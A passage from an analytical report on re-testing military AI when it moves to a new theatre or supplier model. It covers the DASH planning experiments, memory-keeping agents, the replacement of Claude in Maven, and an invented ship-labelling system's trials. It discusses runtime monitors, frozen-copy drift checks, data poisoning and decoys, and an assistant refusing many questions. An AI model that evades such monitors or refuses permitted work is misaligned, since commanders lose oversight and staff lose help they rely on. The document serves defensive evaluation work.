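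Suppose that at one headquarters the search software finds the right document for 95% of questions, and that the model answers 90% of those questions correctly and none of the others. Accuracy is then 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5%. At a second headquarters, where the documents are in several languages, the software finds the right one only 75% of the time. Accuracy there falls to 67.5%, although the model still answers 90% of questions correctly when it has the right document. Retraining the model would do little good, because the fault is in the search. Testers can discover this by checking separately whether the software found the right document and whether the model used it correctly.

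Documents left over from the previous command are a more dangerous problem. If a user asks who may authorise a strike, the tool could give a fluent answer, with a genuine citation, based on rules that do not apply in the new theatre. A test report therefore has to record the instructions, the connected tools and the date of the document library as well as the model's version.

### The DASH planning experiments

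The most detailed public results for AI planning tools come from DASH, a series of US Air Force experiments in Las Vegas. For DASH-2, in summer 2025, six companies and one military team had two weeks to build tools that choose a weapon system for each target. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team behind the series, said the tools generated ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff needed about 16 minutes for three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that this is 400 times as many plans per second.

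Some of the plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the general gave the example of a tool that proposed an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloudy weather. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the tools were language models, but a language model could easily make the same mistake.

The effect of an error like this depends on the local weather, because cloud can hide a target's heat from the weapon's seeker. Suppose a tool chooses infrared weapons for half of all targets and always ignores the weather. If cloud blocks the seeker 10% of the time, 5% of the tool's plans fail for this reason. If cloud blocks it 60% of the time, 30% fail. Testers in the clearer theatre might accept the tool, and its flaw would become serious only after a move to the cloudier one. They can look for the flaw by entering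 the same target twice, once under clear skies and once under cloud, to see whether the proposed weapon changes. They should also check what the tool does when the weather data are missing, since it may assume clear skies.

The Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), is more favourable. It reports that the tools were about as accurate as people, and that in one case a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. The account is compatible with the general's remarks, since people also produce plans that don't work.

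Checking the plans takes up much of the time the tools save. If an officer needs two minutes to check each plan, checking ten takes 20 minutes, longer than the human staff took to write three. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, too many for anyone to check at that pace. The errors were also subtle, so an officer who has just arrived in the theatre may miss them.

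In DASH-3 that autumn, 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48% of the human plans. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) gives several reasons for caution. The Air Force deliberately chose problems outside the staff's normal training and used unclassified approximations of real networks and data. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, but the winning company first reworked the spreadsheets and text so its software could use them. The 97% therefore applies to the tool used with those reworked documents. A new command would have to prepare its own, and testers should use them in the form the command will supply.

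Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, said none of the six tools was ready for operational use. Generating options is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how staff produce an executable plan. If software did each step correctly 97% of the time, and errors were independent, about 67% of plans would be free of errors.

A later DASH experiment put a Space Force officer in charge of a mixed crew to test whether command problems are the same in air and space. One participant called the decision-making challenges "identical", and the experiment's leader said workload data supported this (Edwards, 2026, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*). Workload data can show that air and space staff are under similar pressure, but not that a tool's plans are equally sound for both.

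No public test compares the same planning tool in two theatres. The Federation of American Scientists' policy proposal *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* says that the company Scale AI and its partners are developing tools for the Indo-Pacific and European commands. It recommends separate benchmarks for such regional uses, but acknowledges that there is no consensus on how often to repeat these tests.

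### Agents that store information

An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, choosing its own sources and tools and often storing notes for later. In June 2026 the department launched Agent Network, which will use agents to scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines how much confidence current tests can justify in such systems. It collects 240 testing practices from published documents, mainly American, British and NATO ones, and identifies eight assumptions behind them that hold less well for agents.

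One assumption is that test results remain valid until someone declares a change to the system. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, an agent tracks activity around a naval force and keeps its notes from one watch to the next. The notes mix observations with the agent's inferences, and the officer taking over can't tell them apart. The agent's behaviour changes as its notes accumulate, but the version number stays the same, so nobody orders a new test. If a navy moved this agent to another ocean, the agent's notes would still contain inferences about the old one.

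Richard and colleagues propose approving an agent only for a narrow role under stated conditions. Testers would run each task repeatedly to measure how much the results normally vary, and would examine the steps the agent took as well as its final answer. Once the agent is in service, they could keep a frozen copy of the tested version and periodically give it a sample of live inputs. If the two versions respond differently, information the agent has stored since testing has probably changed its behaviour. Where evidence can't be obtained, the paper recommends setting conditions under which an approval expires and naming someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. A move to a new theatre would be an obvious expiry condition.

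Comparing the tool with its frozen copy is a good way to detect changes caused by memory, but it is less useful after a move. Testers approved the frozen copy for the old theatre, so if both versions give the same answer in the new theatre, both may be wrong.

In their review, Richard and colleagues show that published test methods rest on assumptions that do not fit agents well. They did not test any military agents, so the review does not measure how often such agents fail. Most of their remedies come from other fields, and nobody has shown that these remedies work in military command. Richard and colleagues themselves point out that the conditions for a driverless car, such as road types and speeds, are easier to list than those of a war.

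The case for repeated runs is stronger for language models, because they can give different answers to the same question. An assistant that gets a question wrong one time in five has an 80% chance of passing a single run, but an 89% chance of making at least one error in ten runs. A command that asks each question once before and once after a move may mistake this variation for performance drift.

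### When the supplier's model changes

A command's model can also change without the command moving. Anthropic's Claude, the language model in Maven, had been in the department's classified systems since 2024. Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In February 2026 the defence secretary designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the president ordered agencies to phase out its products within about six months.

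Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, said on 10 September that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models and that the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC's sources said that Claude remained in use until early October, including for operations against Iran. A former official told the broadcaster that such tools are not "plug and play" (吳, 2026, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*). A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of Anthropic in September, so the department could not simply reinstall the earlier model if a replacement did badly (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*).

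Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. These observations are about convenience and speed and do not show which model makes fewer mistakes. No published figures compare the old and new models' errors on the same military tasks.

A replacement model needs testing even if the documents and tools stay the same. Engineers wrote the standing instructions for the old model, and the new one may interpret them differently, send a tool incorrectly formatted input or refuse different requests. The command can reuse its test questions and correct answers because the theatre has not changed, whereas after a move many of the questions are out of date. A command that maintains a good set of local questions can therefore test a replacement fairly quickly.

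It will need to do this often, because the Department of War's January 2026 AI strategy memo makes deployment within 30 days of a model's release a primary criterion for buying it. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) contrasts this deadline with the 18 months Microsoft took to make GPT-4 available in the government's top-secret cloud.

Newer models are often more capable and may catch errors that an old one would miss, so there are good reasons to adopt them quickly. Michael also argues that relying on a single supplier was a mistake. But the memo lists test and evaluation among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers". It requires measures of deployment speed, usage and mission impact, and a benchmark for models' objectivity. It does not set an accuracy test that a new model must pass before it replaces the old one. It also requires designs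 that let other companies replace components easily, which helps a new model fit into the software but does not show that the model's plans are sound.

Thirty days can be enough for a useful test if the questions are ready. Running 200 questions five times each produces 1,000 answers, which take about 33 hours to grade at two minutes per answer. If three suppliers each release four models a year, a command needs about 400 hours of grading a year, or ten working weeks for one person. Writing good questions takes longer, so commands should do it before the next release. They also need authority to keep the old model if the new one fails.

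### Moving a planning assistant from Europe to the Pacific

Suppose the US European Command has tested a planning assistant, and the Indo-Pacific Command, based in Hawaii, wants to use it with its parameters unchanged. Its staff should re-test at least the following:

| What differs | A useful test |
|---|---|
| Distances and logistics | Can the proposed aircraft reach the destination and return with the fuel available? |
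| Time zones | Convert 06:00 on Tuesday in Guam to Hawaiian time (10:00 on Monday). |
| Place names | Find San Fernando in the Philippines, when the request does not say which one. |
| Languages | Summarise the same report in English, Japanese and Korean, and compare the results. |
| Allied procedures | Who must approve the use of a particular Japanese airfield? |
| Retrieved documents | Does each answer cite a current document that applies to this command? |
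| Rules of engagement | Submit one request under both commands' rules. Does the answer change where it should? |

A plan that would work in Europe can fail in the Pacific because the distances are longer. Ramstein Air Base in Germany is about 1,000 kilometres from Warsaw, while Guam is about 2,750 kilometres from Taipei. An aircraft that can fly 3,000 kilometres without refuelling can make the first return trip but not the second. If the assistant uses a route calculator, testers should check that the assistant gives it the right coordinates and refuelling points. More than one place is called San Fernando, for example, and the calculator could return an accurate route to the wrong one.

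People who know the region need to grade the assistant's answers about allied procedures. NATO members share many standard procedures, but American alliances in the Pacific are mostly with individual countries, so an answer that is right for Japan may be wrong for the Philippines. The test should also include questions that the documents don't answer, to check whether the assistant reports this or invents an answer.

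Testers should count wrong answers and refusals separately. Suppose that out of 200 questions in Europe the assistant answers 160 correctly, gets 20 wrong and refuses 20. In the Pacific it answers 120 correctly, gets 15 wrong and refuses 65. In both theatres it is right on 89% of the questions it answers, but in the Pacific it refuses almost a third of the 200 questions. Staff then have to do that work themselves, perhaps at short notice. It would be worse if the assistant refused less often but guessed.

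If the assistant stores notes, testers should run the questions with and without its European notes. They can then decide which notes to keep, such as an officer's preferred format, and which to delete, such as assumptions about ports.

The supplier may release a new model during the move. Testers then need to run both models on both sets of questions, as in this invented example:

| | European questions | Pacific questions |
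|---|---|---|
| Old model | 88% correct | 74% correct |
| New model | 91% correct | 70% correct |

Comparing only the old model in Europe with the new one in the Pacific would show an 18-point fall but not its causes. The full table shows that 14 points come from the move and four from the new model. If the test is large enough to rule out chance, the European command should adopt the new model, while the Pacific command should keep the old one and correct its documents and tools before relying on it.

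## How much re-testing a move requires: a worked example

Suppose a navy has a decision-support system called Lookout, which labels ships in video from a drone that flies ahead of a patrol vessel. (Lookout, the navy and all their results are invented.) Lookout's labels help the crew choose which ships to track or approach. The navy approved it in the Persian Gulf, where it recognised 190 of 200 warships, and now wants to use it in the Baltic with the software unchanged.

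The navy keeps its two requirements from the Gulf. Lookout must recognise at least 90% of warships. It must also label at least 95% of civilian ships as civilian in every main condition, because a crew that mistakes a ferry for a warship may treat an ordinary turn as a threat.

### Comparing the two seas

The testers can start before anyone has flown a drone over the Baltic. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook recommends that developers write a data card for each dataset, recording where the data came from, when and why people collected them, and their known limits. With Lookout's data cards beside a description of the Baltic, the testers can list what is new:

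| | Gulf data | Baltic | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noon sun at midwinter | 41° above the horizon (Dubai) | 6° (Helsinki) | Glare and long shadows hide the deck |
| Weather | Haze and dust | Fog, snow and sea ice | Ice on the rigging changes a ship's outline |
| Background | Mostly open water | Thousands of small islands | The hull merges with the rocks |
| Civilian ships | Tankers and dhows | Ferries and icebreakers | An icebreaker looks like a warship |
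| Warships | Types found in the Gulf | Some types missing from the training data | Lookout picks the nearest type it has |
| Interference | Little during the tests | Jamming and decoys expected | Labels appear on the wrong ships |

Some failures occur only when two conditions combine, such as low sun and ice. If the testers describe each scene by five factors with three settings each, there are 243 combinations, too many to try at sea. But there are only 90 pairs of settings, and 11 well-chosen scenes can include every pair. The Department of Defense's 2024 manual on operational testing lists this method, combinatorial testing, among those testers are expected to use. If 27 of the 90 pairs occur in the Baltic but never in the Gulf data, the testers should try those 27 first.

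A list like this contains only the hazards its writers thought of, so the navy should show it to people who work in the Baltic, such as coastguards and ferry captains. The manual requires a test dataset that the developers never see, with both familiar examples and examples from outside the training data. The testers decide which examples to include.

They choose six main conditions for Lookout: clear daylight in open water, clear daylight among islands, low sun, fog or falling snow, night, and sea ice.

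### What unlabelled images can show

An allied navy films 5,000 ships in the Baltic. The images haven't been labelled yet, but the testers can already measure how different they look from the Gulf images. They train a second model, one kind of shift detector, to tell Gulf images from Baltic ones, then score it on images left out of its training. If the two sets were alike, it would be right about half the time. On 1,000 test images, half from each sea, it would usually score between 47% and 53% by chance, so a score of 98% is strong evidence that the images differ.

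It is weak evidence that Lookout will fail. The second model may be relying on darker water, or on a clock that the allied camera prints in the corner. The testers can reduce this problem by training the second model on the numbers that Lookout computes for each ship just before choosing a label, instead of on the pictures. This mostly removes differences that don't affect Lookout. The testers also need to know how much difference is normal, which they can learn by comparing pairs of Gulf months in which Lookout's accuracy stayed the same.

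A detector can also miss a serious problem. If five of the 5,000 ships belong to a new class of corvette, Lookout could label all five as ferries without the detector raising an alarm, because five ships barely change the images as a whole.

Estimating accuracy without labels is harder than detecting a shift. The simplest estimate is the model's average confidence, which was 65 points too high in the US Air Force test that Simpson described. A better method uses the labelled Gulf images to set a cut-off. If Lookout labelled 95% of those images correctly, the testers find the confidence level that it exceeded on 95% of them. If Lookout exceeds that level on only 86% of the Baltic images, they estimate its accuracy there at 86%. This works if confidence and accuracy fall together, but if Lookout is 99% confident that the five corvettes are ferries, the method wrongly counts all five as correct.

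The number of alarms can mislead too. In the Gulf, Lookout flagged 95% of warships and 2% of civilian ships. In the Baltic, it flags 150 of the 5,000 ships, or 3%. If the Gulf rates still hold, the share of warships, s, follows from:

0.95s + 0.02(1 − s) = 0.03

This gives s = 1.1%, or about 54 warships, of which Lookout has found 51. But if icebreakers have raised the false-alarm rate to 3%, Lookout would produce the same 150 alarms even if there were no warships.

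One label-free check, running Lookout again on mirror images of all 5,000 pictures, does give a firm result. Mirroring a picture doesn't change the type of ship in it, so if Lookout changes its label for 400 ships, at least 400 of its 10,000 answers across the two runs must be wrong. The Department of Defense's guidebook calls this metamorphic testing and suggests it for cases where nobody knows the right answers. The test misses any error that Lookout repeats on the mirror image. For example, it could label an icebreaker a warship both times.

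Unlabelled images can therefore be a reason to stop early or to examine one condition more closely, but they can't justify approval. They also help the testers decide what to label first. The testers can find failures quickly by labelling the strangest images, but they need a separate random sample to estimate accuracy, because the strange images are harder than average.

American guidance does not settle how to measure whether test data match the place where a system will work. The Department of Defense's manual of December 2024 tells testers to define what makes a test adequate. One example it gives is a measure of how closely the test data represent the operational environment. The department's guidebook, published two months later, says that such measures are generally lacking and that testers will probably have to rely on expert judgement until later test results are available. The guidebook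 also warns against test data so similar to the training data that they reveal nothing about new conditions, and against data so different that the model fails and testers learn little.

### How many labelled trials

To label a trial, the testers need the ship's true identity from a source other than Lookout. Most large civilian ships broadcast their identity by radio, and the testers can check a sample of these broadcasts against port records. Each encounter with a ship counts as one trial, however many frames the drone records.

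Suppose Lookout labels a civilian ship correctly with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets n ships right in a row is p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ. The navy wants this chance to be no more than 5% for a system that only just falls short of the requirement. Setting pⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(p)

For p = 0.95 this is 58.4, so 59 trials without a failure support a claim of 95% reliability at 95% confidence. For p = 0.99 it is 298.1, so a claim of 99% reliability at the same confidence requires 299 trials without a failure. Here, 95% confidence means that the test would pass a system below the required reliability at most 5% of the time, not that there is a 95% probability that Lookout is good enough.

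If the drone films 400 civilian ships a day on patrol, it would mistake 20 of them for warships at 95% reliability and four at 99%.

The navy wants 95% reliability in each of six conditions, which takes 6 × 59 = 354 trials. It could instead spread 59 trials across all six, but that would support the 95% claim only for that mix of conditions. About ten of those trials would be in sea ice, and even with no failures the testers could claim only 74% reliability there.

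A test that allows no failures is also very hard on good systems. If Lookout's true reliability is 99% everywhere, it has a 55% chance of getting 59 ships right in a row, but only a 3% chance of doing so in all six conditions. The testers can allow a few failures if they run more trials. Each of these plans supports 95% reliability at 95% confidence in each condition:

| Trials per condition | Failures allowed in each | Total trials | Chance that a 99% reliable system passes all six |
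|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 354 | 3% |
| 93 | 1 | 558 | 20% |
| 181 | 4 | 1,086 | 80% |

The navy picks the largest plan, because with a smaller one it would probably reject a system that works. It has to choose before the trials start. If testers plan for 59 trials, see one failure and then extend the test to 93, Lookout gets two chances to pass, so the risk of approving a bad system is higher than 5%.

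Ships filmed on the same flight share the same light and weather, so they provide less information than ships filmed on different days. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent trials by dividing the actual number by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of ships per flight and r is the correlation between results from one flight. With five ships per flight and a correlation of 0.2, 181 trials give as much information as about 100 independent ones. The testers should film fewer ships per flight or plan for more trials.

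The plan also takes time. At 12 usable ships a day, 1,086 trials last three months, and nobody can test sea ice in July.

These trials measure how often Lookout fails under each condition, but they may miss a rare, dangerous failure. The Department of Defense's guidebook therefore recommends that testers examine worst-case performance separately from average performance, using each test's result to choose the next test. If Lookout mislabels one ferry in low sun, the testers film more ferries in low sun, varying the distance and angle until they know when the mislabeling starts. They must keep these results out of the failure rate because they were looking for failures.

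### How far the Gulf results count

Civilian ships are plentiful in the Baltic, but the drone meets only 30 warships during the trials. Lookout recognises 27 of them. With three failures, the testers would have needed 76 encounters to show 90% reliability at 95% confidence. They could wait for more warships or make some use of the 200 from the Gulf.

Bayesian statistics offers a way to combine the two. The testers begin with a uniform prior, which treats every reliability from 0 to 100% as equally likely. In the arithmetic, this is the same as starting with one success and one failure. They then add the Baltic results in full and the Gulf results multiplied by a weight, w, between 0 and 1:

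estimate = (1 + 27 + 190w) ÷ (2 + 30 + 200w)

| Weight of the Gulf data | Gulf trials counted | Estimated reliability | Probability that true reliability is at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Baltic data alone) | 0 | 87.5% | 38% |
| One fifth | 40 | 91.7% | 73% |
| 1 (pooled) | 200 | 94.0% | 99% |

The requirement is 90%, and any weight above 0.08 lifts the estimate over it, so the choice of weight decides whether Lookout appears to meet the requirement. An official who has already seen the Baltic results and wants approval can therefore get it by choosing a weight that seems cautious, such as 0.1, which counts each Gulf trial as a tenth of a Baltic one.

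The right weight has to come from a judgement about how alike the two tasks are, because the data cannot determine it. If Lookout's true reliability in the Baltic were 95%, as its results in the Gulf suggest, it would still miss three or more of 30 warships about 19% of the time. The Baltic results are therefore compatible with both no loss of reliability and a serious loss. Both tasks use the same drone and camera, and some classes of warship operate in both seas, but the light, the background and other classes differ.

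People who know both seas should therefore write down how much weight to give the Gulf data, and why, before anyone sees the Baltic results. They can set a different weight for each condition, perhaps a half for clear daylight in open water and zero for sea ice. They can also agree in advance to drop the Gulf data if the Baltic results turn out much worse, but they shouldn't otherwise change the weights after seeing those results.

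Giving the Gulf trials a small weight, with stated reasons, seems better than giving them none, provided that the Baltic-only figure appears beside the combined one. Ignoring the Gulf would discard 200 trials of the same software, some of them on the same classes of ship. A weight of zero is still defensible, as Lin and colleagues argue that extending a claim beyond the tested conditions takes additional evidence.

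The Department of Defense's manual tells testers to make the most of all relevant data, including contractors' tests and simulations, and to explain how changes in performance relate to earlier testing. It does not tell them how much weight to give earlier results when a system moves to a new theatre.

### Testing the crew with the system

So far the testers have scored Lookout's labels, but the navy needs to know what its crews will do with them. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, a summary of an expert session at a conference in Seoul, point out that militaries often assume people will correct a machine's errors without testing whether they do. People may also overrule a machine that is right. Both effects fit into one formula:

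team accuracy = a(1 − o) + (1 − a)c

Team accuracy is a(1 − o) + (1 − a)c, where a is the system's accuracy, o is the share of its correct answers that the crew overrules, and c is the share of its errors that the crew corrects. A system that is 95% accurate gives a team accuracy of 92.7% if the crew overrules 3% of its correct answers and corrects 10% of its errors. A system that is 90% accurate gives 96.1% if the crew overrules only 1% and corrects 70%. Helmer and colleagues make the same comparison without the arithmetic, and say that measuring this trade-off is still an open problem.

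The move can change o and c even if Lookout's accuracy stays the same. A crew that knows the Gulf may spot a mislabelled dhow at once but accept a mislabelled icebreaker. Michael Boardman, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, told the session that systems must be tested again, potentially rapidly and in theatre, when the operational environment changes.

Crews are much scarcer than images. Helmer and colleagues expect tests of most systems to have tens of participants at best. Suppose the navy can spare 12 crews. Even if all 12 cope well, the formula for trials without failure supports only the claim that at least 78% of crews would cope well.

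With so few crews, comparing each crew's results with and without Lookout makes better use of them than comparing separate groups. In a simulator, every crew identifies 20 ships in each of eight situations, which cover every combination of Lookout, jamming and decoys being present or absent. Half the crews start with Lookout and half without, so that practice does not favour either condition. A simulator is also safer than a trial at sea, where jamming satellite navigation would endanger passing ships.

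| | Correct without Lookout | Correct with Lookout |
|---|---|---|
| No interference | 84% | 93% |
| Jamming | 80% | 82% |
| Decoys | 74% | 66% |
| Jamming and decoys | 70% | 58% |

Lookout helps in normal conditions but does harm when there are decoys. If 11 of the 12 crews did worse with it against decoys, chance is an unlikely explanation. At least 11 would do worse only about three times in 1,000 if Lookout had no effect. The crews became suspicious of some decoys when they looked for themselves, but with Lookout they more often accepted its label.

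Jamming causes an error that a test of the labels alone would miss. If jamming throws the drone's reported position off by two kilometres, Lookout can correctly label a corvette and the display can attach that label to a nearby ferry. The testers should score both the label and what appears on the crew's chart.

The framework from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the Department of Defense's guidebook summarises, gives more detailed advice on this stage than on sample sizes. Its four parts cover the model, its integration with other equipment, the people who use it, and operational testing. The CDAO says testers should find out whether users know the system's limits, measure their workload in ordinary and unusual situations, and assess training on representative personnel instead of engineers or "golden" crews. It also wants free-play exercises,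 in which participants act without a script. For Lookout, that would mean letting an opposing team design its own decoys after watching the system work. The CDAO acknowledges that some of the survey scales it calls for do not exist yet.

The Department of Defense's manual covers deliberate deception separately, under live-fire testing, which examines whether a system survives attack and how well it destroys targets. These tests must include attempts to fool the AI and poison its data. The manual also calls for operational testers to assess whether users recognise that the system has left its expected range of performance. The navy should run both kinds of test together, because a decoy matters only if it fools the crew as well as the AI.

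### Approve, restrict, retrain or refuse

The trials with civilian ships produce these results, with four failures allowed in each condition:

| Condition | Failures in 181 trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight, open water | 1 | Pass |
| Clear daylight, islands | 3 | Pass |
| Low sun | 4 | Pass |
| Fog or falling snow | 4 | Pass |
| Night | 2 | Pass |
| Sea ice | 17 | Fail |

Lookout labelled an average of 97.1% of the civilian ships correctly across all six conditions. Reporting only that average would have hidden the failure in sea ice. The navy can restrict Lookout to ice-free water and still use it for much of the year.

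The navy wrote its rule for warships before the trials. It would approve Lookout if the probability of meeting the 90% requirement was at least 90%, restrict it if the probability was between 50% and 90%, and retrain or refuse it if the probability was below 50%. It also fixed the weight of the Gulf data at one fifth. The probability is 73%, so crews may use Lookout but must keep their own watch for warships. Pooling the Gulf and Baltic data would have led to approval, and using the Baltic data alone would have led to retraining or refusal.

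A restriction is useful only if crews can follow it. "Do not use in sea ice" is clear enough, but to follow "do not use when decoys are present", crews must first recognise the decoys. The navy could tell them to hide Lookout's labels whenever intelligence reports decoys in the area, and accept that the warning will sometimes come too late.

Software can enforce part of the restriction. The Department of Defense's guidebook describes runtime assurance, in which a monitor checks whether the model can be trusted on each input and, if not, switches to a simpler but more dependable method. For Lookout, the monitor could replace the label with "unknown" when it detects ice, leaving the crew to identify the ship through binoculars. The monitor needs its own tests. According to the guidebook, testers should verify that it reliably detects when the model can't be trusted, that it switches in time,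 and that the fallback works. If the fallback is a person, they must also check for problems such as fatigue and slow reactions. Lookout's crew may also be out of practice with binoculars after relying on labels for a month.

If the navy retrains Lookout on images of ships in ice, the new version needs fresh trials in all six conditions and, if it may return to the Gulf, a regression test on Gulf images. The testers cannot reuse the 17 failures once the developers have seen them. Repeated attempts also raise the risk that a version below the requirement passes by chance. If the navy tests five retrained versions that all fall just short of the requirement, each with a 5% chance of passing, there is a 23% chance that at least one will pass.

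Refusal is right when none of the restrictions leaves a useful system, or when crews do better without it in the conditions they expect to meet most often. If intelligence officers expected decoys on every patrol, the crew trials alone would be a good reason to leave Lookout in port.

### Who sets the pass mark

The navy's decision depends on several numbers that did not come from a calculation: 90% for warships, 95% for civilian ships, 95% confidence and the weight of one fifth. The Department of Defense's manual requires the scope of testing to depend on risk and calls for statistical rigour, but does not set a required reliability, confidence level or number of trials. That is reasonable for a document that covers everything from maintenance software to missiles, but two navies could both follow it and one could run 59 trials and the other 1,086.

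In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) propose a more structured way to make the final judgement. The Pentagon rates new technology on a nine-level readiness scale, from basic principles to a system proven in operation. Browne and Bailey argue that a model can reach level seven, a prototype demonstrated in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They propose five further criteria: alignment with commanders' intentions and rules, justified confidence from testing, governance, data readiness and human readiness. A system must meet a minimum standard on each, so high accuracy cannot make up for untrained crews.

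For Lookout, separate minimum standards would have stopped the navy from averaging good labels with poor crew results under decoys. But a system can pass for one sea and fail for another, so the navy would have to apply all five standards again after the move. Browne and Bailey leave the standards themselves to decision-makers. They ask, for instance, whether a 5% error rate is tolerable for a system that controls a weapon or for one that only makes recommendations. Commanders should answer such questions because they are responsible for the consequences, but they should do so before they know which answers would allow deployment.

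### Setting limits for the patrol

The CDAO recommends introducing a system in phases, for example to selected users first, and agreeing on performance thresholds that trigger intervention. The Department of Defense's manual also calls for timely detection of drift, automatic alerts and a way to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. Neither gives a threshold, so the navy has to work one out.

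Suppose one patrol vessel uses Lookout first, and each week its crew checks 50 civilian ships chosen at random. If Lookout mislabels 2% of them, the rate in a typical condition that it passed, the crew should find about one error a week. The navy sets the limit at four. At a 2% error rate, the crew would find four or more errors in about one week in 56, which means roughly one false alarm a year. If the error rate rose to 10%, the crew would have a 75% chance of reaching the limit within one week and a 94% chance within two. A limit of two would catch the problem sooner, but it would also interrupt the patrol in about a quarter of normal weeks.

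The random choice matters because crews would otherwise report the mistakes they happen to notice, and they notice more in good visibility. Lin and colleagues describe the same problem with driverless cars, where counts of crashes or interventions are a poor measure of safety without the distance driven and the conditions. Ten reported errors could come from 100 ships or from 5,000. The crew therefore has to record every ship it checks, including those that Lookout labelled correctly, along with the weather and any jamming.

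When the weekly check reaches four errors, the crew stops using the labels and sends the images to the testers, who first look for anything the errors have in common. If all four ships had ice on their decks, the patrol has probably operated outside the conditions the navy approved, and the restriction needs clearer wording. If the four were ordinary ferries in clear daylight, the approval is in doubt and the testers need to run new trials.

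## The American directive on autonomous weapons and its revision

The navy that owns Lookout made its own rules for re-testing. American forces have a written policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, whose latest published version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, the Pentagon issued the first version in 2012. In June 2026 President Trump gave the department 90 days to revise the directive.

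### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a selected target, but a model of tank does not. A missile fired at one chosen tank is therefore semi-autonomous, while a drone sent to find and attack any T-72 in a valley is autonomous.

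Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three before fielding. Both groups include the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The third member is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first group and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. The second group verifies that testers assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and that someone will monitor changes in its environment, data inputs and use.

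Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review, as are some defensive weapons that operators supervise, such as those that protect bases and ships from sudden or massed attacks. A Patriot battery guarding an air base in automatic mode would probably qualify. The Army could then move it from Germany to Kuwait without the review, even though Patriot's fatal failures followed its use in unfamiliar conditions. The directive's testing rules would still apply, because they cover exempt weapons too.

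The exemption depends on how commanders use the weapon. They need specific approval to use an exempt weapon in a way that the exemptions do not cover, even if the weapon is unmodified. This rule does not apply if only the location changes and the use stays the same.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover testing or commanders' duties. The directive sets no expiry date for the waiver, so the military could field a weapon under it in one war and use the same weapon in the next, still without the senior review.

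### What triggers a new review

A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if any of its algorithms, missions, operational environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved, and the difference puts the weapon outside the scope of the earlier approval. These factors cover most of what differs in a new theatre.

The directive's glossary does not define "modified version", "operational environment" or "substantially". Whether a weapon's first approval covers a move therefore depends largely on how broadly it described the intended environment. An approval for "land, worldwide" would cover any move on land, while one for "desert in summer" might not cover the same desert in winter. Developers have a reason to prefer the broad description, so the officials should limit it to conditions for which there is test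 evidence. Outsiders can't check whether they do, because the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons.

Four other provisions are relevant to moving a system to a new theatre. After initial operational testing, any change to the system must go through appropriate testing to ensure that critical safety features have not become worse. The part of the department that owns the weapon, usually a military service, must arrange monitoring to identify when changes to the design or the environment require more tests. Testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon's algorithms on new data. Combatant commanders, who direct operations in a region, must use weapons in ways consistent with their testing and approval.

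The table applies these rules to an autonomous weapon that is not exempt and to a decision-support system:

| Requirement | Weapon moved unchanged | Weapon retrained for the move | Decision-support system |
|---|---|---|---|
| New senior review | Unclear | If the differences are substantial and outside the earlier approval | No |
| Testing of changes to the system | No | Yes | No |
| Monitoring for changes in the environment | Yes | Yes | No |
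| Use consistent with testing and approval | Yes | Yes | No |

The table omits the test of rapid reprogramming because testers do it before fielding, not for each move. The test shows that engineers can change the weapon quickly, but not that the changed weapon will work in the new theatre. The directive doesn't specify how quickly engineers must be able to make the change.

### An unchanged weapon in a new theatre

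Suppose the department has approved an autonomous drone that attacks armoured vehicles, after testing it in a desert. A commander in Europe now wants to use it in snow, with its hardware and software unchanged.

Moving an unaltered weapon to a new theatre arguably requires a new senior review. Four of the five items on the directive's list concern the weapon's use and surroundings. If only an altered machine can be a "modified version", those four matter only when engineers also alter the machine. The detailed guidelines also mention "changes to" the intended operational environments, which suggests that a new environment counts as a change to the weapon.

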